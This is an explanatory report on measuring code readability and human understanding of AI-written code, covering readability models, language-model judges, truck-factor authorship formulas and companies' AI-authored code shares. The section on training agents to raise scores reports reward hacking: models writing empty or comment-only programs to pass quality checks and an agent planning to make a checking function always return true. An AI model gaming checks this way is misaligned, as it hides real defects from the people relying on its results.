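Most readability models are built to match an average reader, but readers differ. Vitale and colleagues show a snippet that some people rated 5 and others rated 1. It was short, which may have pleased some, but it had no indentation and its names were obscure. The researchers tested how well a general model could predict whether each person would rate code unreadable, neutral or readable. It was right 64% of the time on one set of ratings and 47% on another.

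They then gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a few of one person's ratings and asked it to predict the rest. This personalised version did worse than the general model. Looking for the reason, they found that about 32% of the ratings in Buse and Weimer's data, and 23% in Scalabrino and colleagues', might contradict another rating by the same person. Nothing in the code seemed to explain the difference. No score can agree closely with ratings this inconsistent, and some of its apparent errors will be errors by the raters.

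Software scores agree with human judgments no better on AI-written code. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human Centered Approach* (2024), 390 programmers assessed 120 AI-generated Java snippets, and existing readability models had a fairly low correlation with their judgments.

### Language models as judges

A language model can consider things that a formula can't, such as whether a comment matches what the code does. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models' readability ratings agree with people's. Its benchmark, CoReEval, contains 656 code snippets that people had already rated. Ten language models scored the snippets under many instructions and settings, which gave more than 1.4 million evaluations.

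The models were more lenient than people, rating 65% of the snippets as readable, compared with 44% for people. For CUDA, the figures were 49% and 16%. Leniency alone would be easy to correct, but the models also ranked the snippets differently. Their correlation with people's ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and zero for CUDA. For Java, Scalabrino and colleagues' older model did slightly better, at 0.31.

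These judgments can also be unstable. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), between 9% and 15% of evaluations gave different scores when the researchers repeated them. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two styles, such as few comments and many, first from a description and then from actual code. The models often chose one style from the description and the opposite one from the code. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, chose by position rather than style. Its two choices matched 90% of the time, but it almost never chose the same style again when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

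Most of the models in CoReEval are now old, and newer models' ratings match people's much more closely. Wang and Barr tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, with the best simple prompt from Ouédraogo and colleagues' study. The correlation between its ratings and people's averaged 0.54 across six sets of code, with individual sets ranging from 0.21 to 0.76.

One of GPT-6.1's failures was on a three-statement snippet that opens a menu. The snippet's 121 human raters gave it an average of 2.6 out of 5, near the bottom of its set. GPT-6.1 listed a one-letter name, unexplained values and a very long final call as problems, but still gave the snippet 18 out of 20.

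### Recovering readable features

Wang and Barr's own approach, BTTF, uses language models to take measurements instead of asking them for a verdict. It relies on the idea that code is harder to read when it is unexpected. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each piece of text that could come next, and the surprisal of the piece that does come next is

*s* = −log₂ *p*.

Suppose the payment module has just looked up a customer's card, and the model gives the name `payment` a probability of 1/4 and the name `q` a probability of 1/1,024. Then `payment` has a surprisal of 2 bits and `q` has a surprisal of 10 bits.

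BTTF combines 11 features. Five depend on surprisal, for example at the beginning of names or in assigned values. Two use another kind of language model to measure whether parts of the program are related in meaning. The other four are traditional, such as the length of the longest line and the number of operators per line. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so a developer can see which features lowered it.

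| Method | Average agreement with people | Lowest and highest of six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Posnett and colleagues' three measurements | 0.53 | 0.32 and 0.75 |
| Scalabrino and colleagues' model | 0.49 | 0.33 and 0.69 |
| Dorn's model | 0.42 | −0.05 and 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.54 | 0.21 and 0.76 |
| BTTF | 0.64 | 0.54 and 0.87 |

BTTF has the best average, but part of its lead comes from a set of only 17 programs, each with two ratings, that Wang and Barr prepared while developing it. Without that set, BTTF averages 0.59, Posnett and colleagues' formula 0.53 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.49. Wang and Barr also used all six sets to choose BTTF's 11 features, so its agreement on new code could be lower.

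A 2011 formula with three measurements agrees fairly well with people's ratings of existing code, about as well as a 2026 language model does, but it often misses changes that make code worse. Wang and Barr made 13 kinds of change that should make code less readable, such as removing comments or replacing names with meaningless ones. For Java, the formula's score fell after only 34% of the changes, compared with 94% for BTTF and 96% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

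### How AI-written code scores

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that, by these measures, AI-written code was broadly comparable to human-written code in overall readability, though it tended to have different problems.

Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026), in *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, asked how much Python someone needs to know to read what agents write. They collected 5,027 files from changes that the agents Copilot, Cursor and Devin had made to popular open-source projects. A tool called pycefr could analyse 3,441 of them. It sorts the constructs in a program into six levels modelled on those for foreign-language proficiency, from A1 for constructs such as a simple `if` to C2 for features few programmers use.

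About 90% of the constructs were at the two basic levels, and only 1.5% were at the top two. Human-written code in the same projects had a similar profile. Temkulkiat and colleagues infer that agents' code may be no harder to maintain than people's, but pycefr only measures vocabulary, and code can be hard to follow even if a reader knows every construct in it. The payment module could use only basic constructs and still charge a customer twice when the bank responds late.

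When AI agents try to make code more readable, they often seem to make it less so, at least as scored by software. Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, searched nearly 1.4 million changes by agents and found that only 0.3% had descriptions that mentioned readability or similar words. The researchers could score the code before and after 403 of these changes, all in Python. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% of cases and fell in 9.7%. The Maintainability Index, which combines lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead measures, got worse in 56.1%.

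Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the agents often degraded the code, but the scores could also be wrong. The code got longer in 71.5% of cases, and the index penalises length even if the new lines make the logic easier to follow. The researchers acknowledge that their measures may miss clarity of intent, and that some changes did more than improve readability. Without people to read both versions, we can't tell how often a worse score meant that the code was harder to understand.

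An agent may also judge readability differently from a human reader. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of 230 Java snippets five times in a row. It made large changes at first, such as renaming variables, splitting up methods and removing comments, then mostly left the code alone. The researchers warn that comments that help people may need protection from this process. If the only record of why the payment module waits a day were a comment, an agent could delete it while tidying up.

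Scoring code only once can also miss gradual decline. Kadam describes an experiment in which 15 agents repeatedly extended their own programs. The structure of the code got worse in 77% of the runs. Instructions to write good code made the code better at the start but didn't slow the decline.

### Simple code that nobody understands

All of these scores describe the text of a program, and none of them shows whether anyone has read it. When Eva leaves team B, nobody there understands the payments code any more, but its cognitive complexity doesn't change. An engineer who has maintained a tangled module for ten years may know it very well, even if it scores badly.

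This was less of a problem when people wrote code by hand, because someone had normally worked through each function while writing it. An agent can produce hundreds of simple functions that nobody has looked at. They could all get excellent scores, and a manager who used the scores to measure understanding would wrongly think the team understood the code.

Simple functions can also add up to a complicated system. Most of the experiments behind these scores used short snippets, which can't show whether people could follow such a system. A line that sets the module's wait to one day is very easy to read, but a score can't show whether anyone knows why it waits that long.

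Scores are more useful for deciding where to test people first. If only one person on a team has passed a test on a module, a high cognitive complexity score suggests that a second person will need longer to learn it. The team could use the score to plan training, but a low score isn't evidence that anyone has already been trained.

### Training agents to raise the score

Developers can have agents revise code until its score improves, or reward a model during training for code that scores well. Some researchers want readability scores for this purpose. Wang and Barr, for instance, suggest that BTTF could guide language model training. But an agent might improve the score without making the code easier to understand.

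An agent can easily lower code's cognitive complexity score without making the code easier to understand. A function with three conditions, each nested inside the last, scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If an agent moves each condition into its own function, the three functions score 1 each, for a total of 3, but the program makes the same decisions as before. The new version may be easier to read if the functions have good names. Otherwise, the reader has to jump between three places to follow what used to be in one.

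More extreme cases have already occurred. Kadam describes REAL, a project that trained models with rewards based on automated checks of their code. When the researchers rewarded quality alone, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which gave the checks nothing to flag. In other work, deleting code earned a perfect maintainability score. Rewarding correct behaviour as well prevents the empty programs, but an agent can also cheat on tests. In one training run, an agent planned to make a checking function always return "true".

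Kadam also compared ten techniques for improving AI-written code. One repeatedly gave a model the complaints from an automated code checker and asked it to fix them. A simpler alternative was to generate several versions and keep the best one. With the same number of model calls, repeated fixing clearly beat this alternative only on the number of complaints, which the model had been working to reduce. A separate AI judge rated the repeatedly fixed code lower for every model in the comparison.

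Kadam therefore recommends evaluating each quality with at least one measure that was not used to improve the code, and having people review a sample. A team that tells its agents to keep cognitive complexity low can no longer use that score as independent evidence that its code is easy to follow. It could instead pick some modules at random, time engineers as they predict what the code does, and check their answers. The agents would have learned no way to improve that result other than writing code that people can understand.

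## Do authorship records show who understands the code?

Software scores describe only the code, but version control systems link it to the people who work on it by storing every change with the name of whoever committed it. If Eva made most of the changes to the payments code, she probably knows it well, and the shop can infer this from its records without testing her. Researchers have estimated knowledge this way for years, but the estimate is harder to trust if Eva only approved what an agent wrote.

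### How to calculate a truck factor

In 1994, someone on the mailing list for the programming language Python posted an imaginary death notice for its creator, Guido van Rossum. They had just come from a meeting where people objected to using Python because it depended so heavily on one man. The truck factor measures this dependence as the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project unable to continue.

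Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's history. They list the source files, leaving out code that came from other projects, merge accounts that belong to the same person, and trace the changes to each file. They then give each developer a degree of authorship for each file she has changed:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC).

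FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not, DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number other people have made. Creating a file counts nearly as much as making seven changes to it. The weights come from earlier experiments on other systems.

A developer counts as an author of a file if her score for it is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for it. Suppose Eva has made ten changes to a payments file, including creating it, and Finn has made four.

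- Eva: 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.321 × ln 5 = 5.51
- Finn: 3.293 + 0.656 − 0.321 × ln 11 = 3.18

Finn misses both thresholds, so only Eva is an author. If he had also made ten changes, he would have scored 4.16 against Eva's 5.26, or 79% of her score, and both would be authors.

The last step is to remove people one at a time, always choosing whoever is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Suppose the project has ten files. Eva is an author of five, Finn of three (one shared with Eva), Gita of two, and Hugo of two (one shared with Gita).

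| Who has left | Files that still have an author | Truck factor so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Eva | 6 of 10 | 1 |
| Eva and Finn | 3 of 10 | 2 |

The truck factor is 2. This method is called greedy because it takes the biggest author at each step without looking ahead, so it can miss a smaller group whose departure would do the same damage.

### What the truck factor found before coding agents

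Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of them and 2 for 31%, so about two thirds seemed to depend on one or two people. Linux had the highest, at 57. The results depended heavily on which files were counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a truck factor of 2, but it would have been 250 if they had included the thousands of installation recipes that outsiders had contributed.

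To check the results, the researchers asked the projects' developers and received usable answers from 62 projects. Of those who gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main developers, but only 53% agreed that the project would be in trouble without them. Most of those who disagreed said that others could take over, and in two projects someone already had.

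The survey is good evidence that commit histories identify who did most of the work. It's weaker evidence that they identify who understands the code, because nobody tested whether those people still understood it. Some developers complained that the algorithm favoured people who had created many files long ago and since moved on. One said that after enough time, the person who first wrote the code also has to read it with "essentially fresh eyes". So forgetting was already a problem for the truck factor when people wrote all the code.

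### Adding other records

Someone can know code well without having changed it. *Degree-of-Knowledge* (Fritz, Murphy and colleagues, 2013) defines a developer's degree of knowledge as a weighted sum of the degree of authorship and a degree of interest, which rises whenever she works with a piece of code in her editor and fades over time. The degree of interest was not correlated with the quantities in the authorship formula, so editor activity seems to provide information about knowledge that commits don't.

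*Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) added code reviews and meetings to authorship records. In its survey of 269 engineers, reviews ranked second only to commits as a way of creating and sharing knowledge. Its formula also halves the credit for each contribution after about five months. On 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, the formula's truck factors differed from the engineers' own estimates by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for Avelino and colleagues' older algorithm. The gain was small, perhaps because the projects had little review data.

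Other researchers have asked whether ownership predicts defects. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied two versions of Microsoft Windows and counted the people who had made less than 5% of the changes to each component. Components with more of these minor contributors had more failures. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) note that failures were more strongly linked to the number of minor contributors than to the code's size, complexity or rate of change. In *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-source Software Projects*, Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015) studied seven open-source projects and also found a relationship between ownership and quality, but concluded that the added value of ownership measures over others was "still to be proven".

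The Windows result doesn't prove that authorship measures knowledge. Occasional contributors may introduce faults because they don't know the component, but they may also be more common in components that many teams need to change, which could have more faults anyway. If Eva merges every change an agent makes to a component, the records will show one strong owner and no minor contributors, whether or not she has read any of the code.

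### Becoming an author with one merge

Suppose an agent writes a new file for the payment module, and the developer commits it under her own name without reading it. Her degree of authorship is

3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 = 4.555.

Nobody else has a score for the file, so she is its author. If Finn then studies the file and changes it ten times, he scores 4.71 and she still has 3.79, or 80% of his score. She remains an author until his twelfth change.

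Repairs can make the error worse, because the formula counts each fix as further evidence that she knows the file. If the file breaks ten times and she merges an agent's fix each time without reading it, her score rises from 4.555 to 6.195.

A whole project can look healthy in the same way. Suppose an agent writes ten files. Eva and Finn merge three each, and Gita and Hugo merge two each, all without reading them. If Eva leaves, seven files still have an author, and if Finn leaves too, only four do. The truck factor is 2, the same as for the project whose authors had written their own files.

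The result also depends on how a team sets up its tools. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who each had a week to build an application with coding agents. In one project, all ten commits carried the name of OpenAI's agent Codex, so the algorithm would treat Codex as the only author, whatever the students knew. But in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, Codex's commits appeared under the developers' own names, and fewer than 2% had any mark of the agent.

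### Taking away credit for AI-written lines

The obvious correction is to stop crediting developers with lines that AI wrote. Cury and Avelino (2025) simulated this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*. They first found GitHub files in which developers had linked to ChatGPT conversations, and compared the code in the conversations with that in the files. On average, developers had copied 39% of the code.

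The degree of authorship counts changes, not lines, so Cury and Avelino used another formula, the degree of expertise. With rounded weights, it is

DOE = 5.282 + 0.232 × ln(1 + Adds) + 0.362 × FA − 0.288 × ln(Size) − 0.194 × ln(1 + Days),

where Adds is the number of lines the developer has added, FA is 1 if she created the file, Size is the file's length in lines, and Days is the time since her last change.

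They applied it to 24 well-known projects. In a share of each developer's files, they removed credit for 39% of the lines the developer had added, then recalculated the project's truck factor. They did this for five shares, from 10% to 50% of the files. Of the resulting 120 truck factors, 86 fell, usually by about two people, and one rose. When 50% of the files were affected, the truck factor fell from 18 to 16 for Microsoft's editor VS Code and from 455 to 374 for Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It stayed at 2 for Vue, another web toolkit.

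Cury and Avelino conclude that such measures may become less reliable as developers use more AI. But the choice of formula seems to matter much more than the correction. In 2016, Avelino and colleagues gave Rails a truck factor of 9, compared with the later figure of 455. Nine more years of history may explain some of the difference, but the numbers are so far apart that a manager could hardly use both.

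The correction is also too weak. Suppose Eva has just created a 200-line file. If she wrote every line, her degree of expertise is 5.35. If AI wrote 39% of the lines, it falls to 5.23. If AI wrote all of them, she still scores 4.12, more than three quarters of the full score. This is mostly because the formula starts everyone at 5.282 and gives her credit for creating the file and for having changed it recently.

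A better formula could remove that credit, but it would still rely on the simulation's assumption that people learn nothing from code they copy. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study found more faults in code they had generated with a chat model than in code they had never seen, so they had learned something from the code they generated. Cury and Avelino didn't test anyone's understanding, so their results show how the truck factor changes under that assumption, but not whether the corrected number is more accurate.

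### Can any reweighting work?

Wheeler argues that no correction can fix these measures, because they are all based on the assumption that someone who authored code understands it. This used to be a reasonable assumption, because code normally entered the records only after a person had written it, and writing it forced her to form at least a temporary theory of the program, in Naur's sense. She can merge an agent's code without forming one.

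A company could give more weight to commits that people reviewed for longer, subtract the agent's lines, or ignore merges that happened too fast for anyone to have read the code. Wheeler objects that after any such adjustment, a developer with a given score could still understand all, some or none of the code. Another developer might understand a file deeply from reading it closely, without ever changing it. Wheeler therefore considers all authorship measures invalid for AI-generated code, though not for code that people wrote and understand. Wheeler doesn't claim that people necessarily understand generated code badly, only that authorship can't show whether they do.

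This objection is too strong, because a record can be useful even if it is compatible with both understanding and ignorance. Suppose the shop tests developers on 100 agent-written files they have merged. They had asked a specific question about 40 of the files before merging, and they pass on 24 of those (60%). They merged the other 60 without comment and pass on 12 (20%). The record wouldn't show for certain whether a developer understands a particular file, but the shop could use it to decide which files to worry about first. Wheeler accepts that authorship was an imperfect guide to understanding even before AI. Data are needed to show how much of the correlation between the two remains when agents write the code.

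Logs of what a developer read or asked also add evidence about her, as Fritz and colleagues' editor data do, rather than just reweighting authorship. Wheeler's argument is stronger for commit histories alone. Among 33 students whom Pinto and colleagues surveyed, a student's share of the team's commits had a correlation of only 0.11 with how well they said they knew the code, compared with 0.35 for the share of the agent's code they said they had read. Neither figure is decisive, because a survey this small could easily miss a moderate true correlation, and the students rated both their reading and their knowledge themselves.

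### A prediction about incidents

Wheeler proposes a test that could prove the argument wrong. Researchers would study many systems that are mostly AI-written and record how long their teams take to deal with new kinds of failure, how often they have to call in others, and how often their first fix fails. Wheeler predicts that the truck factor will not forecast these outcomes and that a measure of comprehension will. Teams with a healthy truck factor and poor comprehension should do disproportionately badly. If the truck factor forecasts the outcomes as well as it did before AI, Wheeler's argument is wrong.

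The paper says nobody can run this experiment yet because there is no comprehension measure for a whole team and system, but part of it needs no such measure. A large company could already check whether truck factors predict how its teams handle incidents, and compare teams that use agents heavily with teams that don't. It would have to allow for other differences between the teams, such as the age of their systems, and know how well the truck factor worked in the first place. Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether losing people would cause trouble, but did not time their repairs.

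If the truck factor still predicted incidents, that wouldn't prove that authors understand the code, because teams with more authors may just have more people available at night. If agents do the repairs, even a good measure of comprehension might not predict how long those repairs take.

### Reviews, questions and later fixes

Review records might be better evidence than authorship records, but they are often missing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project) had no recorded human review. Someone may still have read those changes, but without a record there is nothing to measure.

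The amount of review activity is also hard to interpret. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 changes that five coding agents made to popular open-source projects, to see which ones later needed a fix. Across all projects, the changes that needed fixing had received slightly less review, but within a single project, a change with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, perhaps because difficult changes attract more comments. So a manager can't tell from the number of comments whether a reviewer understood the change or was struggling with it.

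Review comments are more promising. A reviewer who asks "What happens if the bank answers after the second attempt?" has at least thought about how the module behaves, while "Looks good" is almost no evidence of understanding. Shen and Tamkin's experiment offers some support, since the two people who questioned the assistant about the code it had written did best on the quiz, but two people are far too few to settle the matter. Asking a question also doesn't show that the reviewer understood the answer.

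It is no longer safe to assume that a later fix shows that someone understood the code. A fix was once fairly good evidence of this, because someone had to find the fault. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of the agents' changes needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a human's change in the same project. The table shows who opened the fixes.

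| Original change by | Fixes by the same agent | Fixes by another agent | Fixes by a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 69.6% | 3.0% | 27.4% |
| A human | – | 10.9% | 89.1% |

Excluding Codex, whose commits the researchers could not classify, 76.4% of the fixes that agents opened contained only commits by agents. So code can go through several rounds of repair without anyone learning how it works. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that in human teams, experienced colleagues often take over code whose author has left. When an agent repairs its own work, no colleague gains the experience with the code needed to take it over.

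The 27.4% of fixes that came from humans may not all show that someone understood the code. Someone who works out why a customer was charged twice and repairs the module has probably learned something about it. But she may have pasted the error message into a chatbot, which the project's history wouldn't show. The shop could ask her to write two sentences on the cause before she opens the fix, and have a colleague check them against the code.

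Any record can become less reliable once people know someone is counting it. Pinto and colleagues' students had to write their specifications before the code. One team asked an agent for specifications dated from the first day of the project, then rewrote the project's history to include them. GitHub's activity log revealed the rewrite. Agents can write review questions just as easily, so a company that rewards questions should expect more questions but not necessarily more understanding.

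### Feeling that code is yours

Camargo (2026) points out in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* that a developer who says "that's my code" could mean that she wrote it, inherited it, looks after it or has to repair it. Asking about felt ownership, the sense that the code belongs to her, might seem an easy way to find out whether she understands it.

In one experiment, students' sense of ownership of the code and their memory of it fell together. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had students complete three short programs using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55 students.

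| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |

Students' sense of ownership fell by 36 percentage points and their immediate recall by 12. We can't tell from the two groups' averages whether the students who felt more ownership also remembered more.

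Pinto and colleagues compared the partners in 14 pairs, each of which had worked on a shared project. The partner with more commits usually felt more ownership of the code, but didn't report knowing it significantly better. Directing the agent seems to have made the code feel more like theirs without teaching them much about it. Students in the study typically credited themselves with half of the project's ideas and a fifth of its code. Recognising their own ideas in a program could be why people feel they own it even when they can't explain it.

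Feeling responsible for code is also different from understanding it. In the same survey, 52% of students felt responsible for the code's defects, though 58% said they couldn't explain the code to a colleague and 55% that they couldn't modify it without the agent. Six of the 17 students who felt responsible said they couldn't change the code alone. Professional norms may keep this sense of responsibility steady. Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) studied 30 people in *Whose Code Is It?* By Camargo's account, they found that participants felt less possession of code as AI contributed more, but remained about as willing to be accountable for it in live systems.

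Legal responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone feels or knows. Treude (2026) compared the terms of service of widely used AI coding tools. According to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, these terms consistently make the human user responsible for the generated code. The developer at the online shop may therefore have to answer for a double charge even if she never read the line that caused it.

In Camargo's example, a model writes a line that divides by zero, a developer approves it without paying close attention, and a student can't enrol at a university. The model wrote the line, but investigators would also have to ask who should have caught it, who could have stopped the release and who has to restore the service. Camargo warns, citing the researcher Elish, that people may blame whoever was nearest to the machine even if that person had little control over it. If the shop makes one developer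 responsible for the payment module, it should also give her the time to learn how it works and the authority to delay a release.

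## What does the share of code written by AI reveal?

A company can also use its records to calculate the AI-authored share, the fraction of new code attributed to AI. Companies publish this figure more often than any other about AI's part in their programming. Like the truck factor, it is easy to calculate and involves no test of what anyone understands.

### What companies have published

The share of Google's new code written by AI roughly tripled in 18 months. In October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as Fortune (2024) reported. In April 2026, he wrote in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that 75% of "all new code" was "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Meta was aiming for a similar level by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

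Anthropic's figures are higher. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the company's stock market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

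Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as a public measure of the pace of AI development. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none with full autonomy.

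Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

| Figure | Counted out of | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Google: 75% AI-generated | All new code | Whether "code" means lines, characters or changes |
| Anthropic: over 80% by Claude | Lines merged to production | How many of Claude's lines the company failed to attribute |
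| Anthropic: over 90% by Claude | Code contributions | Whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a set of changes |
| Anthropic: 26% led by Claude | Research and development work | Whether people would give the same ratings as Claude |
| Google DeepMind: 88% needing a human | Code changes | Whether the human wrote half the change or one sentence of instructions |

### Why the figures cannot be compared

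Google's 75% and Google DeepMind's 88% can both be true, because an agent may write every line of a change that a person steered. Kainan and Hershman (2026) write in *Agentic process evidence* that Google's figure and one from Microsoft "are not the same measurements". Microsoft's figure comes from its chief executive, who said in 2025 that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories.

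Even figures for a single company can differ widely. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code there, then added that this applied "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged lines at more like 50%, but probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. In January 2026, the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later, the company measured just over 80%, counting only lines merged to production. Claude's share almost certainly didn't fall during those months, because Cherny was giving an impression rather than a measurement of merged lines.

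Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because it can't identify all of Claude's lines, and the other 20% includes code that ordinary software generated automatically. So the 20% is not the share people wrote. Engineers typically merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so if Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% was roughly 1.6 times everything they merged per day in 2024. With the prospectus's figures of 90% and 45 times, the remainder would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. Engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing that much more, so either much of the remainder isn't handwritten or the prospectus's two figures count different things.

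The online shop could calculate very different shares of AI-written code from the same two weeks of work. Suppose the developer commits four small changes totaling 100 lines in the first week and merges one 900-line change from an agent. In the second week, she deletes 300 of the agent's lines and changes an eight-character name in 200 of the remaining 600. Every line is 40 characters long.

| What the shop counts | The agent's part | Share |
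|---|---|---|
| Changes merged in the first week | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Lines merged in the first week | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Lines that survive the second week | 600 of 700 | 86% |
| Surviving characters | 22,400 of 28,000 | 80% |
| Surviving lines, credited to whoever last changed them | 400 of 700 | 57% |

All five are defensible, and none records who made the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. In the payment module, the developer decided to retry failed cards and the agent decided to wait a day, but a count of lines does not distinguish between these decisions.

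The measured share also depends on how very large changes are treated. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected commits to 1,226 open-source projects. Between June 2025 and August 2026, identifiable agents made 6.0% of the commits and 5.5% of the line changes. The two shares are close only because a few human commits were enormous. The mean human commit changed 720 lines, but the median was 21, compared with 60 for Claude Code. If every commit had been the median size for its author, agents would have made about 14% of the line changes.

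### Finding agents that leave no signature

Outsiders usually identify an agent's commits by a signature, such as the agent's account name or a line that credits Claude as co-author. Developers can turn off or replace many of these signatures. Horikawa and colleagues describe a proposed change to a media player that added 8,770 lines and had no agent signature. The project's maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI had only completed lines as they typed, and the record doesn't show who was right.

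To find out whether software could identify agents without the signatures, the researchers removed them from commits and trained detectors on what was left. They tested the detectors on projects not used in training. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, meaning it would score a random agent commit higher than a random human one about 86% of the time.

Agents had made only about 6% of the commits, so even a modest false alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct detections. When the researchers set a threshold for flagging commits, at most 33% of the flagged commits were known to be by agents. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, since the researchers labelled a commit human if they found no sign of AI. The detectors could therefore be somewhat more accurate than these results suggest, but checking this would require knowing who wrote the code.

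Most of the evidence came from the size of the change and the message describing it. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words long when Claude Code wrote it and 10 when a human did. A developer could remove this difference by asking for shorter messages. Using only the code change lowered the AUC to 0.716. Detectors also performed poorly on agents absent from their training data. For Claude Code, one method scored 0.524, where 0.5 is chance.

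Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first, but that counts based on signatures give only a lower bound on agents' activity. A regulator that wanted a reliable figure for the share of code written by AI would need companies to record the author when they commit the code.

### What 90% means for a team

Even a perfectly measured share doesn't show how much code people write or how much they have left to read. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a month by hand. The table shows three things that could happen after it adopts agents.

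| | Lines merged | AI-authored share | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Output grows tenfold | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Output stays the same | 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 900 |
| Output grows twentyfold | 20,000 | 95% | 1,000 | 19,000 |

A company whose staff used to write all of its code would report that AI writes 90% of it whether total output had grown tenfold or stayed the same. If staff used to write 1,000 lines and output grows tenfold, they still write 1,000 lines and may know them as well as ever, but up to 9,000 AI-written lines may have had no human reader. If output stays the same, staff write only 100 lines but have at most 900 others to catch up on.

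The number of AI-written lines that nobody has read is

U = T × *s* × (1 − *r*),

where T is the total number of lines, *s* is the AI-authored share and *r* is the fraction of AI-written lines that someone has read. If the team with 10,000 lines reads 80% of the agent's work, 1,800 lines go unread, more than the team's entire output before agents. Reading at 200 lines an hour, it would need 45 hours a month to get through all 9,000.

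The share also becomes less informative as it rises. When it goes from 90% to 95%, the agent's output in the table more than doubles. Anthropic's figures may be an example. If its two reports measured the same thing, Claude's output per engineer rose from about 6 to 40 times the 2024 total while its share increased from 80% to 90%.

### Is a high share a warning sign?

A rising share is worrying partly because, in several of the experiments on AI-assisted programming, people understood less of a program when AI wrote it for them. It also means there is more code to review. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge. According to Fortune, Cherny submitted 27 changes in one day, all written by Claude. If he had spent ten hours just reading them, he would have had about 22 minutes for each. Another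 Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's impression, and a share of 80% or 90% doesn't show whether it is common.

But a high share can be harmless. Compilers generate nearly all the machine instructions that computers run, and few programmers read them. Compilers leave more decisions to people than agents do, but the example still shows that a large amount of unread code doesn't prove people have lost track of a system.

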